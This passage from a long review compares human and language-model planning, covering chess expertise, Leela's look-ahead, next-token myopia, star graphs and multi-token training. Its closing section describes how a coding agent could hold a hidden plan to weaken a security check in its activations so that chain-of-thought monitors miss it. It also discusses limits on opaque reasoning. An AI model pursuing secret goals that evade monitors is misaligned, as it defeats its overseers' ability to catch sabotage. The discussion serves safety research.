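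William Chase and Herbert Simon built a theory on this in 1973. They argued that masters have stored many familiar arrangements of pieces and that recognising one brings suitable moves to mind, so a master needs to examine only a few lines. Dennis Holding later objected that de Groot had tested too few people to detect a difference in search, and that the weaker players in his comparison were still strong.

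In *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, Gobet (1998) repeated the experiment with 48 Swiss players, using one of de Groot's positions and a 30-minute limit. The table shows the averages for the 12 players at each level.

| Level | Elo rating | Mean depth (single turns) | First moves considered | Positions examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 2200–2450 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 58.0 |
| Experts | 2000–2200 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 58.3 |
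| Class A | 1800–2000 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 56.8 |
| Class B | 1600–1800 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 33.9 |

Masters looked somewhat deeper than weaker players, along fewer lines. The differences in depth and in the number of first moves considered were statistically reliable, but the difference in the number of positions examined was not. Masters also took only about a minute to get their bearings before analysing particular moves, while Class B players took over four. These results partly support both accounts, since greater depth favours search and greater selectivity favours recognition. Depth explained only about 19% of the variation in the quality of the chosen moves.

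How much players search depends heavily on the position. In work by Pertti Saariluoma that Gobet reviews, an international master and a grandmaster examined fewer positions than ordinary masters, 23 against 52. Campitelli and Gobet, in *Adaptive expert decision making*, used very complex positions and found that stronger players searched more and deeper. According to *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, their figures were sometimes ten times those in earlier studies. But Connors, Burns and Campitelli, in *Expertise in complex decision making*, tested 22 players, including six grandmasters, and their results fit de Groot's overall conclusions. The most plausible reading is that strong players calculate only when recognition is not enough.

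### What happens when players have no time

Speed chess offers another test of whether strong players rely mainly on recognition, because if they do, they should play almost as well with only seconds for each move. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, review evidence that seemed to confirm this. Bruce Burns found that results in games with five minutes per player accounted for 64% to 81% of the variation in players' rankings at normal speed. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost only about 100 rating points when playing several masters or grandmasters at once, although critics noted that this drop would have taken him from first in the world to around sixtieth.

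Vidulich and Tsang compared 20 grandmasters playing the same opponents at two speeds, about three minutes a move and about 7.5 seconds. A computer measured how much each move lost compared with the best available one. The average loss rose from 0.20 to 0.38 of a pawn per move, and 18 of the 20 players did worse at the faster pace. Even elite players evidently play better with more time to think. The study does not show whether they use that time to look further ahead or to do something else, such as checking for oversights.

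In an experiment by Jerad Moxley and colleagues, players thought aloud for up to five minutes. The stronger group played the first move they mentioned in 73% of easy positions but only 22% of difficult ones, and their later choices were better than their first. Recognition gave them a good starting point, but calculation often led them to a different move.

### Learning to look further ahead

Chess is too complicated for psychologists to model each player's choices precisely. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a simpler game in which two players place pieces on a board with four rows and nine columns and try to get four in a row. They fitted a computer model to each person's moves. The model scores a position by counting useful features, such as three pieces in a row, and searches a tree of continuations, dropping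 those that look bad. It sometimes overlooks a feature, much as people do. The model also predicted, better than chance, how long people thought and which squares they looked at.

Thirty people played over five sessions. The planning depth that best fitted their moves increased, and they overlooked fewer features, but they did not get better at judging how much each feature was worth. The researchers attribute 36 of the 90 Elo points that players gained to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. They found the same increase in depth among 1,000 users of a mobile app.

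The fitted planning depth was four to six moves, more than players reported. Van Opheusden and colleagues caution that people plan the later moves only loosely, and that their model often keeps searching after its choice is settled. A version that stops earlier gave lower depths but showed the same effect of expertise. In a separate experiment, players with 20 seconds per move planned deeper than those with five seconds but did not play better, because they also overlooked more.

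Skilled players were better at reconstructing from memory the features that the model uses to score positions. The researchers suggest that players who perceive these features more quickly can evaluate more positions in the same time, and so look further ahead. If they are right, recognition and search are compatible explanations, because better recognition helps players search more deeply.

### Depth, lines and recognition compared

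| | Chess masters thinking aloud | Practised four-in-a-row players | Leela's policy network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 5 on average; each player's deepest line averaged 9 | 4 to 6 in the fitted model | Clear to 5 in many puzzles, weak at 7 |
| Lines compared | About three first moves | Several, with poor ones dropped early | Evidence for two |
| Role of recognition | Suggests the first moves to examine | Speeds up the evaluation of positions | Learned preferences can override look-ahead |
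| Extra time on a hard position | Yes | Yes | No, always one pass through 15 layers |

The similar depths are probably a coincidence. People who think aloud leave out whatever they do too quickly to notice, the four-in-a-row figure depends on the model, and the figure for Leela comes from puzzles selected to have long forced lines. The last row shows a clearer difference. People can spend minutes on a difficult move and seconds on an easy one, while the policy network does the same amount of computation each time. The full Leela engine can do more by adding tree search, and Sandmann and colleagues found that with enough search it solves the forgotten puzzles too.

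### What carries over to text

Leela shows that a transformer can learn to represent later steps and use them to choose the present one, without anyone programming it to. It also shows a way for planning to fail that the experiments on text have hardly examined. In the forgotten puzzles, the later moves influence the output, but something else outweighs them. In the larger Qwen and Llama models, by contrast, Ma and Rui could decode the coming rhyme at the line break, but the models barely used it there. A language model could also fail the way Leela does, by preparing a suitable word and then writing a more common one. Sandmann and colleagues point to a related result from Danny Halawi and colleagues (2024), in which language models shown false examples had the correct answer available in their middle layers and overrode it later.

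Leela differs from language models in other ways. Its future moves involve squares that are already on the board, so if a rook will land on h4, researchers can patch the activations for that square. A word that a language model will write six tokens later has no position yet, which is one reason researchers had to search so many layers and tokens for "rabbit". A language model keeps its earlier activations and can reuse a plan, but this version of Leela cannot. Chess puzzles also have one correct line, so the second move nearly follows from the first. Few sentences constrain their continuations that tightly, though a strict rhyme scheme comes closer.

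Levelt's contrast between fluent speech and chess is similarly limited, because fluent speech is probably quite like speed chess, where a practised player relies on what comes to mind at once. Holyoak was doing something closer to slow chess when he tried "drifter" in his poem and rejected it.

Testing a language model that plays chess could show whether look-ahead comes from the game itself or from the way Leela was trained. Adam Karvonen (2024) studied models trained only to predict the next move in written records of games, and found that they keep track of the board. A researcher could give such a model the record of a game that was left out of its training, up to a puzzle position. Just before the model writes the first move of the solution, the researcher would use a probe to look for the third move, then alter the activations the probe reads. If the first move changed to suit the new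 third move, training to predict text would have been enough to produce look-ahead in chess. If it did not, and the model still solved puzzles about as well as Leela's policy network, the model would probably have learned to recognise the winning moves without representing what follows them.

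## Whether next-token training limits or encourages planning

Leela's look-ahead is not very surprising, because it learned from the results of a search. Claude 3.5 Haiku had "rabbit" ready at the line break, even though next-token training seems to favour a model that prepares nothing beyond the next token. Part of the explanation is that, during training, an error in predicting a late token also changes what the model computes at earlier tokens.

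### How a later token changes an earlier computation

At each position $i$, the model gives a probability to the true next token. The loss $\ell_i$ is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is small when the model found the true token likely. Training lowers the sum of the losses over all $n$ positions:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i, \qquad \ell_i = -\log p_\theta(x_{i+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_i)$$

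It does this by repeatedly moving the weights $\theta$ a small step against the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to each weight. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, split this gradient by position. They treat each position $i$ as if it had its own copy $\theta_i$ of the weights, although the copies are all equal. The loss at position $j$ depends on every copy up to $\theta_j$, because attention at position $j$ reads activations from the earlier positions. The gradient therefore has two parts:

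$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_i + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j>i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The single sum measures how the computation at each position affects the prediction made there, and the double sum measures how it affects later predictions. Ordinary training uses both, so it is not inherently short-sighted.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the model's state at a line break is a single number $h$. The loss on the next word is $(h-1)^2$, and the loss on the rhyme word six words later is $(h-3)^2$. Training on only the next word's loss would settle on $h = 1$, for a total loss of 0 + 4 = 4. Training on both losses settles on $h = 2$, for a total of 1 + 1 = 2. This makes the next-word prediction less accurate but the rhyme prediction more accurate.

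The forum post *how llms are and are not myopic* explains a limit to this. The gradient reaches earlier activations but not the choice of earlier words, because under teacher forcing the training text stays the same whatever the model predicts. The model therefore gains nothing by favouring "His" to make the rest of the line easier to finish, and the post describes such training as blind to consequences.

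Next-token training can still produce backward planning, because the people who wrote the training text planned ahead, and their plans shaped the earlier words. A model that anticipates "accountant" is therefore better at predicting the "an" before it. During training, the "accountant" feature is in effect a guess about the writer's next noun. When the model generates its own text, there is no writer who might choose a different noun, so the same feature works as a plan.

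### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu and colleagues give two explanations for why an early activation might help with a later token. Under *pre-caching*, the model computes something because it will help later, even if it is useless for the next token. Under *breadcrumbs*, the computation that helps most with the next token happens to help later too.

It is often hard to tell pre-caching from breadcrumbs. The forum post mentions evidence that models retrieve facts about the Eiffel Tower, such as its location, as soon as they process the name, although the next word is probably "is". That looks like pre-caching, but if knowing that the subject is a building in Paris helps even slightly to predict the next word, it could be a breadcrumb.

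Wu and colleagues separated the two with what they call myopic training, which removes the double sum from the gradient. A later position can still read the activations of earlier ones, but its errors no longer change how the model computes them. Any use later positions make of those activations must then come from breadcrumbs. The "myopia gap" is the loss of the best myopic model minus the loss of the best ordinary one.

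They first built a task that rewards pre-caching. The model reads a sequence of random numbers $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, each with a random switch $z_n$ that is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

The model only has to copy the current number when the switch is off, but it needs the sum of the sines of the previous ten numbers when the switch is on. A two-layer network would struggle to compute ten sines at once, but it could compute and store one at each position, then add up the stored values when the switch is on.

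The model learned this method through ordinary training. Probes showed that the first layer at each position held the sine of the current number, although that position does not need it. The model computed these sines even at $p = 0.01$, where a given sine goes unused about 90% of the time. Always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26. The model's loss was 0.096 at $p = 0.01$ and below 0.02 at higher values of $p$, while the short-sighted models scored between 0.97 and 1.26, little better than always answering zero.

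The gap was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens.

| Model | What it can read from earlier positions | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Activations trained to help all later predictions | 3.28 |
| Short-sighted | Activations trained only for their own next token | 3.40 |
| Short-sighted, reading an ordinary model | The ordinary model's activations, held fixed | 3.26 |
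| No access to earlier positions | Nothing | 5.33 |

Reading earlier activations lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the short-sighted model gets 1.93 of that reduction, so about 94% of the benefit needs no pre-caching. In the third row, each position only has to predict its own next token because another model has done the preparation. This lowers the loss by only 0.02, so preparing for later tokens makes the ordinary model only slightly less accurate.

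Wu and colleagues continued training open Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with and without the double sum, and found that the gap grew with model size. They started every model from an ordinary checkpoint because they had too little data to train the larger ones from scratch, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The forum post reports a similar trend in eight models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, each trained in its own way from the start, but it gives no figures.

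Multiplication shows the extra computation more concretely. Wu and colleagues had GPT-2 models multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to either five or ten digits. Predicting a padding zero requires no calculation, so an ordinary model can use those positions to start working out the product. The ordinary model did better with the longer padding and got 99% of products of two five-digit numbers right. The short-sighted model got 39% right with the shorter padding and 5% with the longer.

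A model can plan a good deal even when the gap is small. The "accountant" feature helps predict the very next token, "an", so short-sighted training could produce it too. Planned rhymes are also too rare to change the average loss much. Conversely, a large gap need not indicate planning, because a model can pre-cache facts about the Eiffel Tower without having chosen any later word.

Gemma-3 27B may be a clearer case of pre-caching. It copies the rhyme to the line break, where the rhyme does little to help predict the first word of the new line. A researcher could test this by training an ordinary and a short-sighted version of one model and comparing them on articles and couplets. If this reading is right, the short-sighted version should still choose "an" before "accountant" but should no longer store a rhyme at the line break.

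### Why teacher forcing may prevent planning

Critics of language models often argue that small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each token has about an 87% chance of going wrong somewhere in 200 tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, reply that this is a problem of carrying out a plan. The model may still have learned the right next step at every point, and a program that checks and backtracks could recover the plan. They object instead that a model trained with teacher forcing may never learn the right first step.

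Their example is a "star graph", in which several arms lead away from a central start node. The prompt lists the connections in random order and names the start and the goal, which is the end of one arm. The model has to write the path between them. With the connections 8→5, 1→6, 7→2, 1→4, 6→7, 4→8, a start of 1 and a goal of 2, the answer is 1, 6, 7, 2.

| Node to predict | Part of the answer already given in training | What the model has to do |
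|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | Trace back from the goal: 7 leads to 2, and 6 leads to 7 |
| 7 | 1, 6 | Look up the connection that starts at 6 |
| 2 | 1, 6, 7 | Look up the connection that starts at 7 |

Only the 6 requires look-ahead, because node 1 leads to both 4 and 6. The model can look up every later node from the one before it, since teacher forcing always supplies the correct one. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

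The shortcut also removes most of the information the model could have used to learn to trace the path. Once the lookups work, only the error on the first node remains, and the model gets that node right reliably only if every step of the backward trace is right. With ten possible operations for each of five steps, it would have to find one combination among 100,000, with almost no signal that it was getting closer.

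Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on 200,000 such problems. The models fitted the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape and size they chose the right arm about as often as chance, which is one in five for graphs with five arms. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen neighbour of the start, the models almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

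Two changes to the training support their explanation. When the models wrote the path backward from the goal, so that every step was a lookup, even small models trained from scratch learned the task. When the researchers instead hid the true answer behind dummy tokens, which made the lookups impossible, the models often failed to learn the task. On some easier graphs, though, they solved new problems, and they learned the nodes nearest the goal first.

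Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories have the same structure. A writer may decide on the backstory before the conflict, although the reader learns of the conflict first. A model trained with teacher forcing could learn to write a resolution that follows from the earlier text, without learning to set up a conflict that the backstory can resolve. They did not test this.

Under teacher forcing, a failure to plan adds little to the training loss, as the choice between "a" and "an" shows on a small scale. In the telephone conversations that Smith counted, "an" made up about 7.7% of the articles directly before a noun or adjective. A model that had learned only this proportion would have a loss of 2.56 on each "an" and 0.08 on each "a", or 0.27 on average. Perfect planning could therefore reduce the average loss per article by at most 0.27. If the model fails to predict "an" during training,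 the text still contains the correct "an", and the model predicts "accountant" from there. When the model writes for itself, a mistaken "a" stays in the text and rules out "accountant", but the training loss includes no penalty for that.

### How far the star graph generalises

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, showed that small changes make the star-graph task learnable with teacher forcing. These included hiding some of the true answer during training, training on branching trees and testing on stars, and sometimes placing the goal partway along an arm. When the goal is only two steps away, the model needs a short backward trace, which it can learn and then extend. Frydenlund argues that the original task is hard because every training example requires the whole trace at once.

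In a further test, models first had to write out, for every arm, the node next to the start and the node at the end. They learned to list the nodes of one kind in order but not to match them with the others, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. Matching the two ends of an arm involves no choice between arms, so Frydenlund concludes that the models' difficulty is in reconstructing the arm, not in planning. This distinction is weak, because the look-ahead that the task requires is tracing an arm back from the goal. Still, the result suggests that the models lacked a multi-step operation, which they might learn from easier examples.

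Ordinary text probably contains many such examples, because early words depend on later ones at many distances. The choice of article depends on the next word, while "like" in "like a starving rabbit" sets up a rhyme three words later. The star graph has only one distance, so it may exaggerate how much teacher forcing hinders planning in prose. However, each of Frydenlund's remedies stopped working as the arms became longer or more numerous.

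Having transformers memorize the graph during training, instead of reading it in the prompt, helps much more. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), transformers that did this and were trained on the next token found paths of six to ten steps that they had not seen before. On graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes, they could learn to pick the correct first node even when it was the only node of the path they trained on. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) keeps teacher forcing but inserts future goals, such as a later node on the path, into the training text, which also lets models solve longer star graphs.

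Together, the replies are fairly convincing that next-token training does not rule out planning, but they don't show how much data and computation it wastes before a model learns to plan.

### Training on several tokens at once

Researchers can measure some of that waste by training a model to predict several future tokens from each position. If $k$ is the number of tokens, the loss becomes

$$L_k(\theta) = \sum_{i} \frac{\ell_i^{(1)} + \ell_i^{(2)} + \cdots + \ell_i^{(k)}}{k}$$

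where $\ell_i^{(m)}$ is the loss at position $i$ on the token $m$ places ahead, which has its own output layer. With $k = 1$, this is the ordinary loss. After training, the model writes one token at a time with the first output layer and ignores the others. Any improvement must therefore come from what it learned, since the way it generates text is the same. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model released in 2024, used a version of this method.

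*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of training on the star graph and two puzzles. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. In 3-SAT, it assigns true or false to variables so that every condition in a list holds. In both puzzles, a good first token depends on the whole solution. The last two rows come from *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025), which tested block-stacking problems.

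| Task | Next token only | Two tokens | Seven tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star graph, two arms | 50% | 100% | |
| Countdown | 60.3% | 60.4% | 64.9% |
| 3-SAT | 10.4% | 28.2% | 87.5% |
| Block stacking, least training data | 45.6% | 51.3% | |
| Block stacking, most training data | 77.9% | 79.3% | |

The effect ranges from very large to almost nothing. In block stacking, the advantage shrinks as the training data grow, as we would expect if next-token training could learn the same skill, only more slowly. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern on a graph that branches at every node, where the lookup shortcut does not work. Next-token training improved there with more data and larger models, although two-token training usually still did better.

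They explain the advantage with a simplified two-layer transformer. The extra output layer reads the lower layer directly, so the lower layer gets its own training signal and learns to attend to the goal. The upper layer then only has to find the node that points to the goal. With next-token training, the signals for the two layers mix, and the model does not learn to work backward from the goal. The proof covers a star graph with two arms and three nodes on each path, but they also saw the same attention pattern in an eight-layer model on larger graphs.

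Multi-token prediction has drawbacks on ordinary text. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that multi-token objectives consistently made models worse at predicting the immediate next token, as in the example with $h$. In *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026) find that the method mostly captures short-range dependencies, and they propose training models to predict a summary of the coming text instead. Predicting two extra tokens would be enough to get from "is" to "accountant", but not from the line break to most rhyme words.

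### What scale, tuning and reinforcement learning add

Larger models plan for articles and rhymes more often, which is consistent with training to reduce next-token loss. A small network can lower its loss more by correcting large errors elsewhere than through a reduction of 0.27 on an occasional article. A larger network has already made those bigger reductions and has capacity left for rarer ones. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly against others, such as the greater depth of large models.

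McCoy and colleagues (2024) similarly reason from the task of next-word prediction, and predict that a language model's accuracy will depend on how probable the task, the input and the correct output are. The small Qwen-3 models that always wrote "a" are a simple case, because "an" is the less probable output.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model further on examples of helpful answers, seems to improve planning that the model already does. Nainani and colleagues compared Gemma-2-2B before and after this tuning on 24 programming problems that the tuned version had solved. The tuned version improvised on 11 of them and planned on 13. The untuned version solved all 11 of the first group but only 7 of the second. The tuned version's perfect score results from how the problems were chosen, and the problems that call for planning may be harder.

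In one case, the program had to compute a tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid. The untuned model had a feature for the "2" in the correct formula, $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$, but also one for a minus sign, which led it to write a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign feature, the model wrote the correct formula. The untuned model therefore had a suitable plan but followed a different one. Maar and colleagues also tested untuned versions of nearly all their models. These rhymed less well than the tuned versions but also passed the regeneration test.

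Reinforcement learning on the model's own output removes the blindness to consequences. The model writes a whole answer $y$, receives a reward $R(y)$, and the training changes the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid \text{prompt},\, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})\Big]$$

In reinforcement learning, the reward for the whole answer scales the training update for every token in it. Suppose "an accountant" earns 1 and "a accountant" earns 0. Training reinforces only the correct phrase, so "an" becomes more likely because of the word that follows it. A model could likewise earn more reward by starting a line of verse with words that make the rhyme easy to reach.

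That is a reason to expect more planning, but the model can also earn the reward by writing out its reasoning instead of planning in its hidden activations. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* reports on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning on twelve kinds of task. In one task, the model had to say whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. Probes predicted its answer at about chance level while it was counting, and with more than 90% probability only after it had counted the last digit. On easier tasks, the early activations held a rough indication of the answer.

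Reinforcement learning on final answers thus does not by itself make a model plan far ahead in its hidden states, at least on problems that need several steps of calculation. Testing one model before and after such training, on rhymes as well as sums, would show whether the training makes it plan further ahead internally or write its plan out in the text.

The learning method may matter too. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) analyses two methods mathematically. Policy gradient follows the formula above, while Q-learning estimates the future reward of each possible next step. In this analysis, Q-learning has an advantage over policy gradient because it keeps a variety of correct solutions even at perfect training accuracy. If one route to a goal fails, a model that has learned several can use another.

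### The pressures on a speaker

People also learn from the language around them, but when they speak they work under limits that the training loss does not contain.

| Pressure | Effect on a speaker | Nearest equivalent for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | A long silence may cost the turn, so people often start with only a phrase ready | None, because the loss contains no cost for hesitating |
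| Memory | Keeping later words active takes effort and can interfere with the present word | Earlier activations stay available, but each position has limited capacity to prepare for later ones |
| Time | Under a deadline, people start sooner and plan more while talking | The same number of layers for every token, unless the model writes out its reasoning first |
| Being understood | People check whether the listener can tell which dress they mean | None in next-token training; later training on human ratings adds something similar |

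Speakers have a reason to prepare a whole phrase before starting it, because they want to avoid pausing partway through. They also have a reason to prepare no more than that, because many words are hard to remember at once. People usually plan between one noun and one phrase ahead, which is probably a compromise between these pressures. A language model that minimises next-token loss faces neither pressure, so there is no reason to expect the same compromise from it.

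Next-token training should produce planning where knowing a later word makes an earlier one much easier to predict, and where the model has capacity to spare. It does little to encourage storing information that the model can look up later, as most open models do with the rhyme word. How far ahead a speaker plans should depend on deadlines and mental load, while how far ahead a model plans should depend on its size and on how often that kind of planning lowered its loss in training. Speakers and models could still plan alike in particular cases. Both benefit from preparing "accountant" before producing "an", because a wrong article is an error for the speaker and raises the model's loss.

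Training on written text can even reward a model for looking further ahead than the author did, because authors revise. The student who typed "sunny, cosy" wrote the next line before going back to change "cosy" to "warm". If the next line prompted the change, a model trained on the finished poem has to predict "warm" before reading the line that led to it. The model will do so better if it can anticipate that line, which the student had not yet written when typing "cosy".

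## What planning horizons imply for AI designs that imitate humans

Some AI safety researchers hope to build powerful systems that stay within human abilities by imitating people. People know roughly what other people can do, how they fail and how to check their work, so a system with the same limits would be easier to supervise than one whose limits nobody knows. Planning experiments are relevant because researchers can measure how far ahead both people and models plan.

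### Two ways to stay within human limits

*Cognitive Emulation*, a February 2023 proposal by the London start-up Conjecture, describes AI that would play chess well for the same reasons people do. Conjecture wants to reproduce the steps of human thought rather than copy the brain, and would use any kind of software that does no unaccounted-for computation underneath. It calls computation that works without anyone knowing why "Magic", and wants engineers to use little of it and keep track of where it is. Such a system should fail in the ways people fail, and an organisation should be able to replace a person with it without behaving very differently.

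Conjecture does not expect a language model to meet this standard just by learning from human text. The company writes in *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) that the logic of large language models is "entirely different from how humans think". Conjecture would instead divide a task into steps that people can read and edit, use language models sparingly for particular steps, and keep a person involved. It accepts that these systems would be less powerful than the largest models.

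*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats existing language models trained only on text as predictors of what the collection of their training data would have picked up. A prompt acts as a condition, so the model continues as if that text had turned up in the data. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the title, naming a research group, it wrote an introduction that promised a full solution.

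Hubinger and colleagues propose choosing conditions under which the most likely author of the text is a capable person doing useful work, such as safety research. They see no reason to expect a system that only copies demonstrations to outperform the people who gave them. A predictive model might, because it could predict the work of a better researcher than any in its data. They put the limit at what any conceivable group of humans could produce. If a user asks for more than that, the most likely author is an AI, possibly a harmful one, and the model would predict what that AI would write. The safety of this approach therefore depends on what users ask for, not on a limit on the model's abilities.

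### Why predicting people can be harder than being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting what people write can take more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as "8,633, 89, 97". The writer picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them. To predict the rest of the line from "8,633", a model has to factor it, which becomes far harder as the numbers grow. The numbers appear in a different order from the one in which the writer chose and calculated them, just as a Cretan improviser may choose the last word of a couplet first.

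The same difficulty arises with time. Someone can spend an hour on a rap battle or days on an article, but the model has to predict each word of it in one pass through its layers. Yudkowsky also points out that an actress who guesses which mistakes a person will make and acts them out does not become as error-prone as that person.

Some readers objected that the post compares a task with a level of ability, and that most tasks, including chess, leave room for improvement beyond the best humans. This objection does not affect the narrower conclusion that training on human text keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. That conclusion undermines the idea that human text by itself limits a model to human ability, but it does not show that any particular model has exceeded that ability. The text that Qwen-3 14B learned from surely included many carefully planned poems, yet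 the model rarely prepares a rhyme more than a few words in advance.

### Whether similar text implies a similar process

For imitation to preserve human planning limits, systems that produce similar text must work in similar ways, systems that work in similar ways must plan similar distances ahead, and later training must not change how far ahead they plan.

Language models can produce similar text without planning it in the same way. When writing a rhyming couplet, Gemma-3 27B carries the rhyme forward to the line break, while Llama-3 70B looks back at the first line, and a reader cannot tell from the couplet which method produced it. Models can also produce the same words as people through a different process. English speakers seem to choose between "a" and "an" after assembling the sounds of the next word, whereas in Qwen-3, features for the whole noun drive the choice.

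A system that closely matches people, mistakes included, need not work as they do, because a good predictor can learn ordinary mistakes as a pattern, like Yudkowsky's actress. It has much less opportunity to learn how people's speech breaks down after brain damage, so the way a damaged model breaks down is better evidence about its process. The model that Yang and colleagues damaged resembled people with aphasia in confusing words with related meanings, but not in confusing words that merely sound alike.

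Conjecture avoids this inference by specifying the process in advance. But it would still use language models for some steps, and each model adds unwritten computation to the system.

### Why a speaker's horizon is the wrong limit

Even an AI that exactly copied how a person works would not have one fixed planning horizon, because speakers prepare a single noun or a whole phrase depending on the deadline, practice and how easily the words come. A copy with no deadline, or with room for more words in memory, would probably plan further ahead using the same process.

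More importantly, the range of one to four words covers only the nouns that speakers have ready when they start talking. People also plan days or years ahead, in explicit thought and on paper. Someone organising a burglary needs only a few words ready at a time while discussing it. Showing that a system never had more than one phrase ready would be no evidence about whether it was working towards a goal months away.

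A faithful imitation of people would include long-term planning. Hubinger and colleagues expect a model that predicts people well to have mechanisms for this, because it has to anticipate what people do, and people plan for the long term. They worry that further training could lead the model to use these mechanisms to choose its own actions.

The need to take notes may be a more useful human limit to copy. Working memory holds only a few items, so people who develop a complicated plan usually write parts of it down or talk it over, which leaves traces others can find. Someone can still keep a simple intention secret for years. A transformer doesn't need notes in the same way because it can reread its earlier activations. Its limit is the number of successive computations it can do before it writes a word.

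### What later training does to the limit

Hubinger and colleagues ask whether a model remains a predictor after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards it according to people's ratings. The model might still be a predictor, with training only conditioning it to predict the kind of author who earns high ratings. Or training might keep the goal-directed part of the predicted author and discard the rest, since a model that always plays one helpful agent no longer needs to predict everyone else. They consider the first outcome plausible but uncertain. To make it more likely, they suggest mixing in ordinary pretraining or penalising the model for moving away from its pretrained version.

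The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model $\pi$ and the pretrained model $\pi_0$. Training then maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence, and the ideal result gives each answer $y$ the probability

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the pretrained model writes a certain kind of answer 1% of the time, and that this answer earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. With a penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.2$, the answer's weight rises from 0.01 to 0.01 × $e^5$, or about 1.48, against 0.99 for everything else, so the trained model would write it 60% of the time. The penalty restricts the trained model to answers that the pretrained model could already have written, but training can still make rare ones common.

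The penalty also applies only to output probabilities, so it would not change if a model learned to settle on its conclusion earlier in its hidden activations but still wrote the same text.

The strongest models of 2026 are trained to do more than predict human text. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model draws on the company's work in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer even if no person could have written it. High scores from such models therefore do not show that prediction alone takes a model past human ability, but developers cannot assume that a model has human limits just because its training began with human text.

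### Plans that a monitor cannot read

Developers read models' chains of thought partly to catch a model that intends to cheat or cause damage. Suppose a coding agent plans to weaken a security check in the fourth file it edits. A monitor can catch the plan if the agent has to write it down to remember it through the first three files. But if the agent can hold the plan in its hidden activations while choosing harmless-looking edits that prepare for it, the monitor sees only ordinary edits.

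Hanna and Ameisen study implicit planning partly because it could let a model pursue a secret goal without alerting monitors. They conclude that such planning is still "nascent" in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, where planning several tokens ahead is rare. Planning the word "accountant" one word ahead does not help a model hide a secret goal. But the ability grew with model size, and they recommend continuing to monitor it. They also kept their tasks simple because models of this size struggle with complex planning, so their results do not show what a more capable model would do on a harder task.

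The strongest models are almost certainly much larger than 14 billion parameters, though developers rarely publish their sizes. Reinforcement learning may also increase planning, because a model's early words affect the reward it gets later. Large models already seem able to do a good deal without writing. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, 2025) tested models on maths problems with no written reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that take people 3.5 minutes. The length of problem that models could solve half the time had been doubling every nine months, and at that rate it would reach about nine minutes by December 2026. The test measured unwritten calculation rather than planning, but a model would need some unwritten calculation to work out a complicated plan in secret.

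Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah propose a way to bound such hidden work in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that does not pass through something people can interpret, such as written text. They want systems that can reason at length but have a low opaque depth, so that long reasoning has to appear in writing. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, define the measure more precisely and estimate it for a standard transformer as

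$$L \cdot (4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is how many numbers represent each token, and $S$ is the number of tokens. For an invented model with 60 layers, $d$ = 4,096 and $S$ = 131,072, the depth is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 4,920. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60.

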